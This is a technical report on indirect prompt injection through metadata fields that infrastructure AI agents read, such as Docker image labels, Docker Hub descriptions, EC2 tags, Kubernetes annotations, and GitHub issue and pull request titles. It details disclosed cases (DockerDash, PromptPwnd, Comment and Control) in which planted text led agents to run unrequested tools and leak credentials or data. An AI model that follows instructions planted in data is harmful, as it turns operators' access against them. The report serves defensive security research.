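# Prompt injection through metadata fields in AI agents that manage infrastructure

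## Infrastructure metadata and the agents that read it

Prompt injection through metadata fields is an attack on AI agents that manage computing infrastructure. An attacker writes text into a metadata field, such as the description of a software image or the title of a proposed code change, and an agent later reads that field during its ordinary work. If the agent's language model treats the text as an instruction, the agent may carry it out with whatever access its operators have given it. The attacker needs no account on the agent and may never interact with it directly.

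In this report, an infrastructure agent is a large language model with tools that inspect or change servers, clusters, cloud accounts or build pipelines (the automated sequences that compile, test and release software). A metadata field is a named slot in a record that describes a resource or an event, such as a label, tag, title or log attribute. Some fields accept only a date or a value from a short list, while free-text fields accept any or nearly any string. Engineers designed these fields for people and conventional programs. A billing program can group machines by the value of a "team" tag but cannot follow an instruction written there, whereas a language model can.

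The free text is also a large part of why operators want language models for this work. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and IT operations, that much operational work is searching for evidence across many tools, and that important context is in work orders, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. An operator who hid all such text from the agent would lose much of the benefit.

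### One cycle of an agent

The survey follows one incident throughout. An engineering team deploys a routine update, and one of its services becomes slower than its agreed target. The agent retrieves recent changes, finds out who owns the service, and runs a few queries on telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces a system records about itself). It then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any action that changes the system must pass policy checks and a trial on a small share of traffic, with a rollback available if things get worse.

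Mechanically, each step in such an incident is a turn of the same loop:

1. An alert or a question arrives as text.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments.
3. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and gets a record back.
4. That software turns the record into text and adds it to the model's context, the body of text the model works from when it produces its next output.
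5. The model either answers or makes another tool call, and the loop continues.

Many agents make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The agent's software calls a tool, and the server returns a result, usually as text. Since a June 2025 revision, the server can also return a structured object, although the specification recommends repeating the object as text so that older software can read it. MCP standardizes the form of this exchange but does not require a result to record who wrote each value, so a result can contain a machine-computed checksum and a stranger's description without distinguishing their sources.

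The harm a misread field can do depends on the agent's tools. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's level of autonomy as a triple, $A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}}, T_k^{\text{write}}, G_k)$, where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only query, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set that can change something, and $G_k$ is the set of checks that the agent cannot bypass. They also separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. At the lowest level, the agent only retrieves and summarises, so a planted sentence can do little more than spoil the answer, though an engineer may then act on that answer. At the highest level, the agent submits changes and verifies the results by itself. The survey found the published evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete for agents that change configurations.

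### A harmless description, followed through the cycle

A container image is a packaged application together with the files and settings it needs to run. Its builder can attach labels, which are pairs of a key and a value. Docker, whose software builds and runs such images, gives an example in its documentation with a version and a short description. Its inspection command prints an image's labels as JSON, a common text format for structured data, so the output for that example would look like this:

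```json
{"com.example.description": "Web application", "com.example.version": "1.0"}
```

Suppose a developer at another company wrote those two labels into the image's build file and published the image. Weeks later, an engineer asks an agent what the image is for. The model calls an inspection tool, the tool returns the line above, and the surrounding software pastes it into the context after the engineer's question.

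Before the model processes any of this, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are short fragments of words and punctuation, and replaces each with a number. The splits vary by model, but the key "com.example.description" becomes several tokens, the quotation marks and the colon become one or more, and "Web application" becomes perhaps two. The model receives a single sequence of numbers that holds the operator's instructions, the engineer's question, the field names and the field values. A JSON parser enforces the difference between a key and a value, but the model can rely only on punctuation and a tendency, learned in training, to treat quoted text after a colon as content.

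Chat formats place special markers around a tool's result, and developers train models to give such results less authority than a user's request. But the markers usually surround the whole result, so a description written by a stranger has the same authority within it as a checksum computed by a machine.

In this case nothing goes wrong. The model replies that the image contains a web application at version 1.0, and the engineer moves on. Still, the answer depended on two words that someone outside the company chose, and nobody checked them. (The flaws that researchers reported in Docker's own AI assistant ran through metadata of this kind.)

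Standard metadata formats still allow free text. The Open Container Initiative, an industry body that sets common formats for container images, defines standard keys for image annotations, a form of metadata that overlaps with labels. According to the list of these keys on Docs.rs, a documentation site for programming libraries, the build date must follow a standard date format and the licence must be a valid licence expression, but the description can be any human-readable string and the contact details are freeform. The Open Container Initiative also forbids software that reads annotations from raising an error when it finds an unknown key. This rule keeps old tools working when someone invents a new field, and means that an unfamiliar field is not in itself a sign of a problem.

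Labels and annotations overlap in practice. According to Docker's *Annotations*, annotations describe an image's components and labels describe Docker resources, but an annotation may end up attached to the image's configuration as a label. An agent that inspects an image can therefore find the builder's text in more than one place.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, who tries to get past content restrictions or make the model reveal its developer's instructions. Most research assumed this arrangement until 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve while serving someone else, making the user a victim or a bystander. Greshake and colleagues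 demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built around OpenAI's GPT-4.

Their account of delivery methods fits metadata quite well. Passive methods leave the text where a search or lookup will find it, such as on a public page or in a code repository. Active methods send it to the model, as with an email that an assistant processes automatically. An image description is passive because its author publishes the image and waits. A pull request, which proposes merging a code change into a project, is closer to active delivery if its arrival triggers an agent. A web request is also closer to active delivery because it immediately creates a log entry.

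In 2023, Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and they called language models "vulnerable gatekeepers to systems infrastructure". The comparison fits the cause of the problem because many applications combine developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context with no reliable way to keep the two apart, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The comparison fits the effect less well, because a processor executes every valid instruction it receives, whereas a model may ignore planted text, report it or follow it, and different models may respond differently to the same text. However, the 2023 experiments suggested that an attacker need not spell out each step, because a model could sometimes work out the steps from a stated goal.

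Ordinary access controls do not stop this because of what Norm Hardy called the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a program that has it to use it on their behalf. In 1988 Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to modify that file gave its name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

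An infrastructure agent is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example. An outsider writes text in a metadata field, and the agent makes the change using credentials from its operators. The cloud service allows the change because the agent's account has permission, and the audit log records an authorised action. Hardy's compiler worked as designed when a user supplied a file name where it expected one, but a metadata attack succeeds only if the model also wrongly treats a description as a request. Defenders can therefore intervene in how the model interprets the text or in the authority the agent uses to act.

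### What the fields allow, and who writes them

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across a group of machines, lets a single object carry both tightly restricted and nearly free-form metadata. According to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*, a label value can have at most 63 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dashes, underscores and dots, so it cannot include spaces. Kubernetes' *Annotations* allows any string as an annotation value, including spaces, special characters and whole JSON documents. The only limit is a total of 256 KiB for all the annotations on one object, including their keys.

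The gap exists because the two fields serve different purposes. Kubernetes uses labels to select objects, so they need to be short and easy to compare. Annotations hold any other information that tools or teams record. Suggested uses include branch names, the phone numbers of the people responsible, and user directives that change how software behaves. Genuine annotations therefore already contain instructions for conventional programs, so a filter that treated every instruction in an annotation as hostile would flag normal configuration.

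Image tags are also tightly restricted. A tag is the short version marker at the end of an image's name, such as "2.0" or "latest". Docker refers readers to the naming rules of Distribution (2024), an open-source library for handling image names. Under these rules, a tag must start with a letter, digit or underscore, which can be followed by up to 127 letters, digits, underscores, dots or dashes. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI distribution spec* sets the same 128-character limit. Image labels have no comparable limit. Docker requires only that a label's value be a string, and it does not parse JSON stored there.

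The terms "label" and "tag" don't indicate what text a field can hold. Kubernetes tightly restricts the text in its labels, while Docker labels can hold almost any text. A resource tag on Amazon Web Services (AWS) can hold a sentence, but an image tag cannot contain a space.

The table lists these fields alongside others that agents commonly read. The entries for cloud tags come from the providers' tagging rules, those for branches from the Git manual, and those for request headers from the HTTP standard.

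| Field | Permitted characters | Maximum length | Who can normally write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes label value | Letters, digits, dashes, underscores, dots; a letter or digit at each end | 63 characters | Accounts with permission to change the object, and automated controllers |
| Kubernetes annotation value | Any string | 256 KiB for all annotations on the object | As for labels |
| Image tag | Letters, digits, underscores, dots, dashes; no dot or dash at the start | 128 characters | Accounts that can publish to the image's repository |
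| Image label | Any string | None stated | Whoever builds the image |
| AWS resource tag value | Letters, digits, spaces and a few symbols such as + = . : / @ | 256 characters | Accounts with permission to tag the resource |
| Google Cloud label value | Lowercase letters, digits, underscores, dashes | 63 characters | Accounts with permission to update the resource |
| Git branch name | Most characters, but no spaces, control characters, colons, question marks, asterisks or backslashes | None in Git's naming rules; hosting services add their own | Anyone with write access, and anyone at all in their own copy of a public project |
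| Commit message | Practically any text | None in Git | Whoever makes the commit |
| Pull request title on GitHub | Any text on one line | 256 characters | On a public project, by default, anyone with an account |
| Log field that copies a request header, such as the browser's name | Printable characters, spaces and tabs | None in the HTTP standard; servers often stop at about 8 KB | Anyone who can send the server a request |

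Individual services can set stricter limits than the general rule. According to AWS's *annotations* page, AWS Batch limits each annotation value on a Kubernetes job to 255 characters, which still leaves room for a few sentences.

Who can write to a field also matters, and this last column varies even more than length and character set. An attacker needs some permission in the cluster to change a Kubernetes annotation, and that permission may already offer simpler ways to cause damage. The header field holds less text in practice than an annotation, but anyone who can reach the web server can fill it, and the server logs the value without anybody's approval. Commit messages and pull request titles on public projects have both permissive formats and open access. Restricted fields such as label values and image tags rule out ordinary prose, but a model can still read words joined by dashes.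 The discussion of typed schemas considers how much information a short value can still carry.

An account can fill a field with text that someone else wrote. Kubernetes lists the Git branch as something an annotation might record. When a build tool copies a branch name into an annotation, the cluster's records show the build tool as the writer, even though whoever named the branch chose the text. Write permission is therefore a weaker guide to where a field's text came from than the table may suggest.

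Fields also differ in how long a check on them stays valid. Users and tools can change Kubernetes labels at any time, while changing an image's labels requires a new build. However, a publisher can point an image tag to a different image with different labels. A reviewer's check of the labels therefore stays valid only if the agent later identifies the image by its digest, a checksum of its content, rather than by its tag.

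### Injections in structured data on the web

People already put instructions for AI systems into structured fields, at least on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed the 31,206 matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

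Of these, 1,996 were in structured data, mostly in JSON objects that publishers embed in a page for search engines and that visitors never see. The paper gives their share as about 26% of the injections in page bodies. That figure seems to be calculated from a total of 7,500, which includes 284 injections in site-wide files such as site maps. As a share of the 7,216 in page bodies alone, it is nearer 28%. The structured-data cases came from only 76 hosts. The category excludes another 7,887 injections in custom HTTP response headers and 221 in page metadata. With those included, roughly two thirds of all the injections were in a named field of some kind.

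The people behind these texts differ from the attackers in an infrastructure case. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Thousands were meant to stop AI companies from reusing content or to expose automated visitors, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The owner of a cloud account seldom wants to obstruct the agent that manages the account, so the concern in infrastructure is text from outsiders.

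The survey also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were asked to summarise the pages. Models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, in 1.1% when they received HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and in 0.2% when they received the raw server response. The rate for small models reached 8% on plain text. The raw-response rate is somewhat understated because about a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model. The snapshots caused few errors and still lowered the rate, which suggests that visible structure helps a model tell content from instructions. However, a snapshot may also leave out some of the hidden text. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

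These rates come from a summary task without tools, so they do not indicate how often an agent would take an action. The search for known English phrases misses disguised wording and other languages, and Khodayari and colleagues present their total as a lower bound. Most importantly, they measured web pages and HTTP responses, not image registries, cloud accounts, code repositories or server logs, so the 26% does not estimate how often anyone plants text in infrastructure records.

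## Image labels and cloud resource tags

Text planted in an image label or a cloud tag stays with the stored resource and does nothing until someone asks an agent about that resource. The question is usually routine, such as what an image contains or who looks after a server. Researchers, most of whom work for companies that sell security products for AI systems, have publicly demonstrated such attacks on Docker's AI assistant and on a cloud security assistant. There is much less public evidence of attacks through Kubernetes metadata.

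### Why agents read tags

When a security tool finds a problem on a cloud resource, someone has to fix it, and a tag may be the only thing on the resource that names a responsible person. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026), Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues at the security company Sola Security describe agents that identify this person. A tag that contains an email address names an owner directly. If a tag instead names a group of resources deployed together, the agent can use it to find a code repository, then the repository's pull requests, and finally an author who still works at the company. The system gives a person named in a resource's metadata the highest level of ownership, the same as the people who build or run the resource.

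Gilat and colleagues tested the system on 100 AWS resources in one organisation. It found 92.1% of the verified owners, weighted by the strength of their connection to the resource, while a general-purpose agent with no prior knowledge of the organisation found 54.8%. The organisation did not use the standard owner and team tags, and the improvement over the general-purpose agent came from work records and code history. Tags are therefore useful to such an agent but not always essential. The test used the organisation's ordinary records, so it does not show how the system would handle a hostile tag.

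If an intruder changes the email address in an owner tag, a conventional program with no language model will also send the finding to the wrong person.

### DockerDash

Ask Gordon is an AI assistant built into Docker's command-line tool and Docker Desktop, an application developers use to run containers on their own computers. Noma Labs, the research group of the AI security company Noma Security, found that an attacker could take control of the assistant through a label on an image, and named the flaw DockerDash.

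The Hacker News (2026) described the attack from Noma's report. Someone publishes an image with planted text in a label. When a user later asks Ask Gordon about the image, the assistant reads the image's metadata, including every label. The model treats the planted text as a task and sends a tool call to Docker's MCP gateway, a program between the assistant and the MCP servers. The gateway accepts the call as a normal request from a trusted source, and the tool runs with the user's own Docker privileges. No step in this process checks the label or requires anyone to approve the call.

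Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, blamed the gateway for failing to distinguish descriptive metadata from a pre-authorised instruction. But the model has already turned the label into a well-formed tool call by the time the request reaches the gateway, and that call can look the same whether it began with the user's question or a stranger's label. SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* reports a fuller version of Noma's diagnosis, in which the assistant trusted all image metadata, the gateway treated the assistant's requests as user-authorised, and the tools had access to view a large part of the system. A gateway can still block a dangerous command or ask the user about it, but to reject a call because a label prompted it, the gateway would need a record of the request's origin, which MCP does not require.

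The same label and the same model mistake could cause different harm depending on where Ask Gordon was running, because its tools differed. In cloud and command-line use, the assistant could run Docker commands, so the planted text could lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine. In Docker Desktop, the assistant had read-only permissions and could not run those commands.

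Even with read-only access, an attacker could learn which tools the user had installed, how Docker was configured, which directories the containers could open and how the network was laid out, according to The Hacker News. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* also lists environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts and often include passwords or access keys.

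Infosecurity Magazine reports that the planted text could also make Ask Gordon include this data in outbound web requests, which would let the attacker steal it. One route was displaying images, because software that loads an image from a web address has to contact that address, and the address itself can contain data. A permission system that only checks whether a tool changes something will not catch this, since the request changes nothing on the user's machine.

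Noma rated the code execution as critical and the data theft as high in severity. The Hacker News presented the attack as a hypothetical scenario, and neither it nor SecurityWeek reported any use against real victims.

Noma reported the flaw to Docker on 17 September 2025, and Docker confirmed it on 13 October. Docker released the fixes in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 on 6 November. Noma published its findings on 3 February 2026, after users had had about three months to update.

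In version 4.50.0, Ask Gordon stopped displaying pictures from user-supplied addresses, which closed one way for data to leave. It also began asking for explicit confirmation before running any MCP tool, whether built in or added by the user. SecurityWeek calls the first fix a block on "image tag injection", where "tag" seems to mean the markup that embeds a picture in text, not the version tag of a container image.

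Neither fix changes how the model reads a label, so a planted description can still distort the assistant's answer or lead it to propose a tool call. The user then has to notice that the call is unrelated to the question. The discussion of limiting and checking an agent's actions covers the weaknesses of confirmation prompts.

### Descriptions on Docker Hub

The same release fixed a second way to inject prompts into Ask Gordon, found by researchers at Pillar Security, another AI security company. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) reports text planted in a repository's description on Docker Hub, Docker's public site for sharing images. The repository's owner writes this description, which appears on the repository's web page.

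In the demonstration, the user asked Ask Gordon to describe a repository. The repository's description contained a short pointer to an outside web page. The assistant fetched that page and followed the longer instructions there, listing the user's software builds and retrieving their logs. It then sent this material, along with the chat history, to a server the researchers controlled. The sequence took seconds, and the assistant never asked for consent.

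A tight length limit on the description would have done little here, since most of the instructions were elsewhere. Identifying the image by its digest would not have helped either, because the description is part of the web page and the owner can rewrite it without changing the image.

Cohen argues that the attack would have worked even if Docker had restricted the assistant to a list of approved web domains, because the planted text was on Docker's own site. Such a list would indeed have let the text through, since any sensible version would include Docker Hub. The argument is less convincing for the rest of the attack, because the assistant in the demonstration also fetched its instructions from an outside page and sent the data to an outside server. A strict list covering all its requests would have blocked both.

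Strangers misused Docker Hub's description field on a large scale before assistants read it. Docker (2024) announced in April that the security company JFrog had identified millions of repositories that contained no images but had malicious links in their descriptions. Docker played down the danger because a person had to find one of these pages and click on a link, but an assistant that fetches links by itself removes the need for that click.

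Cohen rates the severity at about 8.6 out of 10 on the standard scale for software flaws. Docker did not issue an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, because Ask Gordon was still in beta when Pillar reported the problem. A security team that relies on CVE alerts could have missed the flaw.

### A label that ordinary code mishandled

A label can also be dangerous when no language model reads it. In June 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to software makers, published advisory ZDI-26-363, *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution*. It concerns the code of Docker's MCP gateway.

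An image that packages an MCP server can carry a label with a structured description of that server. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN648* (2026), a copy of Docker's own advisory circulated by a French security response team, reports that the gateway copied the label's contents into a data structure with fields for both descriptive details and settings that control how a container runs. These settings included which parts of the host computer the container may open and which user account it runs under. The gateway added them to the command that launches the container without checking where they came from.

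Whoever made a malicious image could therefore gain full administrator access to the computer of anyone who referred to the image directly or used a catalogue that drew on it. Docker's gateway had a safeguard against a program gaining extra privileges from inside its container, but this did not help because the container already had excessive access when it started.

Docker fixed the flaw with version 0.42.2. The gateway now takes only descriptive fields from the label and ignores anything that would control the container. This works because a conventional program can act on a label only in the ways its programmers provided. Once Docker removed the code that passed label values to the launch settings, the image's author could no longer use the label to change them.

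Strict parsing would not have stopped DockerDash, because the harmful text was in a value meant to be descriptive, and a strict parser accepts such values. A parser can confirm that a description is a string under a certain length, but it cannot tell whether a language model will read that string as a request.

The two flaws also differ in how reliably they can be tested. An affected version of the gateway processes the same label the same way every time, so a tester can reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. Ask Gordon's behaviour depended on how a model responded to text, so a test that passes with one wording or model may fail with another.

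The severity scores don't reflect this difference, but the classifications do. *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, gives the gateway flaw 8.6 out of 10, the same as Cohen's estimate for the Docker Hub attack. GitLab classifies the gateway flaw as argument injection, a long-established type of bug in which untrusted text adds options to a command. Cohen assigns the Docker Hub attack to a newer category, for software that puts untrusted text into a model's prompt without neutralising it.

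### EC2 tags and a security assistant

Anyone can publish an image on Docker Hub, but an attacker normally needs permission inside a cloud account to edit the tags on its resources. A tag attack therefore tends to start after an intruder has broken in. Orca Security, which sells a cloud security platform, described such a case in 2026 and tested part of it.

In Orca's scenario, an intruder takes over an exposed program that runs in a Kubernetes cluster and allocates cloud costs to teams. The intruder cannot reach any other machine on the network and finds only one useful permission, which lets the program edit tags on EC2 instances (virtual machines rented from AWS). A cost program could plausibly have this permission, since companies commonly use tags to record which team is responsible for a machine. The intruder then plants text in the tags and waits for a security engineer's AI assistant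 to read it.

Orca's researchers assumed the break-in rather than carrying it out. They installed their own copy of Prowler, an open-source tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, and gave it read access to EC2 instances in a demonstration account. They planted the tags themselves, ran a scan, and then used Prowler's assistant, Lighthouse AI, which answers questions about the findings.

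The researchers tried three tags, each with a more intrusive aim:

1. The first was meant to make the assistant talk like a pirate, a common and harmless way to check whether planted text has any effect.
2. The second was meant to make it end each response with a list of its tools, which would show an attacker what the assistant could do.
3. The third was meant to make it run a particular tool and include the output in its response.

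Orca presents these trials as a working demonstration. The third matters most for infrastructure because text in a tag led to a tool call that the user had not requested. The tool only listed the providers in Prowler's own reference catalogue, so the call did not change anything in the cloud account or expose a password.

Orca calls the technique "AI-induced lateral movement". Lateral movement means spreading from one compromised system to others. The Prowler test showed that a tag can influence an assistant's choice of tool, but it did not achieve lateral movement. What an intruder gains depends on how much the assistant can access that they cannot. For someone who can only edit tags, an assistant that can read a whole account is a valuable target, but not one that can only look up public reference material.

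The planted tags were openly worded as system commands, so an engineer looking at the instance would probably have noticed them. Each was well within AWS's 256-character limit, which suggests that the limit offers little protection. Orca does not report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how likely it is to work.

Orca concedes that prompt injection through a tool's output "isn't trivial", because developers build constraints into their systems and because models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour. Its researchers maintain that the attack can still work because models do not inherently separate data from instructions. Both points are plausible, and deciding how much weight each deserves requires measuring how often the attack succeeds.

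Orca also describes a simpler variant, in which a tag leads the assistant to recommend a malicious web address as if it were Prowler's documentation. The target is the engineer, so the assistant does not need to run any tool. Even an assistant that cannot change anything can pass on an attacker's message to an engineer who trusts it. Orca presents this as an alternative for attackers whose injection fails, but the example tag was itself an instruction to the model, so this is arguably prompt injection too. Orca's suggested defences include masking free text before the model reads it, which the discussion of sanitising fields covers.

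### Kubernetes labels and annotations

Published work on Kubernetes shows that text in a label or annotation can reach an agent, but it includes no confirmed attack in which planted text caused an agent to take a harmful action. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes clusters, gives its model a read-only tool that can fetch any object in the cluster by type. Objects normally come with their labels and annotations, so the model would see both unless the tool removed them.

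In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) lists annotations and labels among the content an attacker might control, and describes a crafted annotation as one way to make an agent delete or reconfigure a running application. The paper presents a security design and reports no measured attack rates. Its worked example of an injection uses a log line instead of an annotation.

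The best-documented Kubernetes case also involves logs. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026), testers planted text in an application's log output and confirmed a full attack on a live test cluster, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the agent. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that debug cloud systems, tests logs, stored error reports and build output, but has no category for resource tags, labels or annotations.

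K8sGPT is an open-source tool that uses language models to diagnose Kubernetes clusters and can repair some problems automatically. GitLab's *GHSA-rp7v-4384-hfrp* (2026) describes a prompt injection flaw in the repair feature, which turned configuration written by the model into a Kubernetes object without validating it against the original. The entry does not identify the field that carried the planted text. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-rp7v-4384-hfrp*, the finders shared their working example only with the maintainers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a label or annotation was involved.

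*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Straiker that used labels and annotations to make a harmful manifest (a file describing what Kubernetes should run) look routine. The planted text, however, reached the agent through telemetry.

Despite this gap in the evidence, the results for Docker and EC2 are a reason to expect that the attack could work on some Kubernetes agents. An annotation can hold far more text than an EC2 tag, and an agent that fetches a whole object receives the annotation in much the same way as Ask Gordon received an image label. The results do not show how often the attack would work, particularly because models and the software around them differ.

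The gap may exist partly because permission to edit annotations can be dangerous by itself. Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* documents an annotation that puts certain traffic-control objects under automatic management. If someone adds it to an object that Kubernetes does not recognise, Kubernetes deletes the object. Podala Narasimha warns that an agent with write access to its own part of a cluster might widen its cloud permissions by editing an annotation, and recommends that a separate platform team control the link between cluster accounts and cloud permissions.

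Attacking an agent through annotations would most benefit an intruder with narrow permissions, or an outsider whose text a build tool copies into the cluster. Podala Narasimha proposes a benchmark that would plant text in annotations while an agent carries out ordinary Kubernetes tasks, but leaves the experiment to future work.

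## Titles, issue text and commit messages in build pipelines

A title or description posted on a code-hosting service can trigger an agent immediately, unlike an image label. Many GitHub projects run an agent whenever somebody opens a pull request or an issue (a bug report or request posted on the project's page), so the agent may start by reading text that a stranger wrote seconds earlier.

Most published cases are demonstrations that researchers ran on their own copies of a project. But in one case, at the coding-tool company Cline, someone published an unauthorised release and users downloaded it.

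### How an event starts an agent

GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows. A workflow is a file in which a project's maintainers list the events to respond to and the steps to take. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe how data moves through one. Suppose a stranger opens an issue on a project that uses an agent for triage, the sorting and labelling of new issues:

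1. GitHub matches the event to the workflow and starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.
2. The runner receives a structured record of the event, with separate slots for the issue's number, title, body and author.
3. The runner also receives whatever credentials the maintainers have assigned to the workflow.
4. A reusable component, which GitHub calls an action, builds a prompt and starts the model.
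5. The model makes tool calls on the runner, for example to add a label, post a comment or run a shell command.

GitHub gives the workflow a token for acting on the repository, and the agent normally needs a key to call its model. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells security products, wrote in a June 2026 analysis that a runner may also hold cloud credentials and the tokens used to publish a project's packages. An outsider's text and the project's secrets can therefore arrive on the same machine within seconds of each other.

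By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from a workflow triggered by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the project. Maintainers who want automatic review of outside contributions can choose a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, that makes the secrets available. The restriction does not apply to workflows that start when someone opens an issue.

AI agents are common in build pipelines. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI action. These counts include workflows that only a maintainer can start.

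### Two routes from the title to the model

In the first route, insertion, a maintainer writes a prompt with a placeholder for the title, and software fills it in before the model starts. The title then appears among the maintainer's instructions, without the markers that usually surround a tool's result.

In the second route, retrieval, the prompt gives only the issue's number and the agent calls a tool to read the issue, so the title arrives in the tool's result. In principle, this gives the model a better chance of recognising the title as outside material.

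Keeping untrusted text out of the prompt and letting the agent retrieve it may not help much in practice. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 study from the security company Aikido, Daelman found that an outsider who could start a Claude Code workflow could almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token. This held even when the outsider's text was not in the prompt and Claude collected it with its own tools. Daelman gives no count of attempts, so "almost always" is hard to compare with other results.

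Maintainers were careful with titles even before prompt injection, because if a workflow pastes a title directly into a shell command, the shell may execute part of it. They usually prevent this by first copying the title into an environment variable, so that the shell treats it as data. Google's triage workflow for its Gemini CLI project did this, but it then inserted the variable's contents into a prompt, where the model could still follow instructions in the title.

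Planted text can also cause a change after the model has finished. Wang and colleagues describe an issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex project. In one job, the model chooses labels for an issue and returns them as JSON. A second job, which doesn't use a model, reads the answer and applies the labels. An attacker who influences the answer can affect the second job even if the model has no tool for editing issues. Here the result is wrong labels, but an attacker could do more harm in a workflow that approves changes based on a model's answer.

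### PromptPwnd

Daelman identified four products that maintainers could configure dangerously: Gemini CLI, Claude Code Actions, OpenAI Codex Actions and GitHub AI Inference. Outside text entered through issue titles and bodies, pull request descriptions and commit messages. A workflow was at risk if it passed this text to a model that also had valuable credentials and tools for running commands or editing the project.

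Two of the products were safer by default because they did not run for users without write permission. The table shows what removed this protection.

| Product | Configuration that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code Actions | `allowed_non_write_users` set to `"*"`, which lets anyone start the agent |
| OpenAI Codex Actions | `allow-users` set to `"*"`, together with a `safety-strategy` weaker than the default |
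| GitHub AI Inference | `enable-github-mcp` set to `true`, which gives the model access to GitHub tools with privileged tokens |
| Gemini CLI | Outside text in the prompt, combined with secrets and tools that can edit issues |

A maintainer might well choose the first setting deliberately, because most people who report bugs in a public project have no write permission, and a triage agent that ignores them is of little use.

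Daelman described in detail an attack on the Gemini CLI project's triage workflow. The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Text planted in an issue led the model to write credentials into that issue's public description. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report, and no user lost anything.

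Aikido, which offers a scanner for the flaw, also said the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but did not name them. Daelman acknowledged that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and some required a collaborator's permissions.

Wang and colleagues, some of them from the security company 360, later measured the pattern more systematically. They built a program that traces whether an outsider's text can flow from an event record into a prompt, and from there to a sensitive action. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and found 519 possible flaws. They confirmed 496 of these as exploitable under their assumptions, or about 3.7% of the workflows. Of the confirmed flaws, 343 were previously unknown. They prioritized 187 of the new flaws for reporting and heard back from 26 maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 by the time of writing.

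Such a program can show that the text reaches a model with tools available, but not that a particular model will follow instructions in it. The 3.7% therefore describes how maintainers configure workflows, not how often an attack would succeed.

The same team examined 1,033 actions that their developers had listed or described as using AI. Only 21 offered a setting for controlling who may start them. The share is still only about 3% after excluding the 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model. With most of these actions, a maintainer who wants to keep strangers out has to build the check into the workflow.

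### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that work with GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University as his collaborators. The title of Guan (2026), *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, plays on "command and control", the term for the server from which an attacker directs compromised machines. These attacks needed no such server, because the attacker put the instructions in a GitHub field and received the stolen credentials through a GitHub comment or commit.

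| Agent | Field with the planted text | What leaked, and where | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token, in a comment on the pull request | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key, in a public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue's body | Four credentials, in a file the agent committed | $500 |

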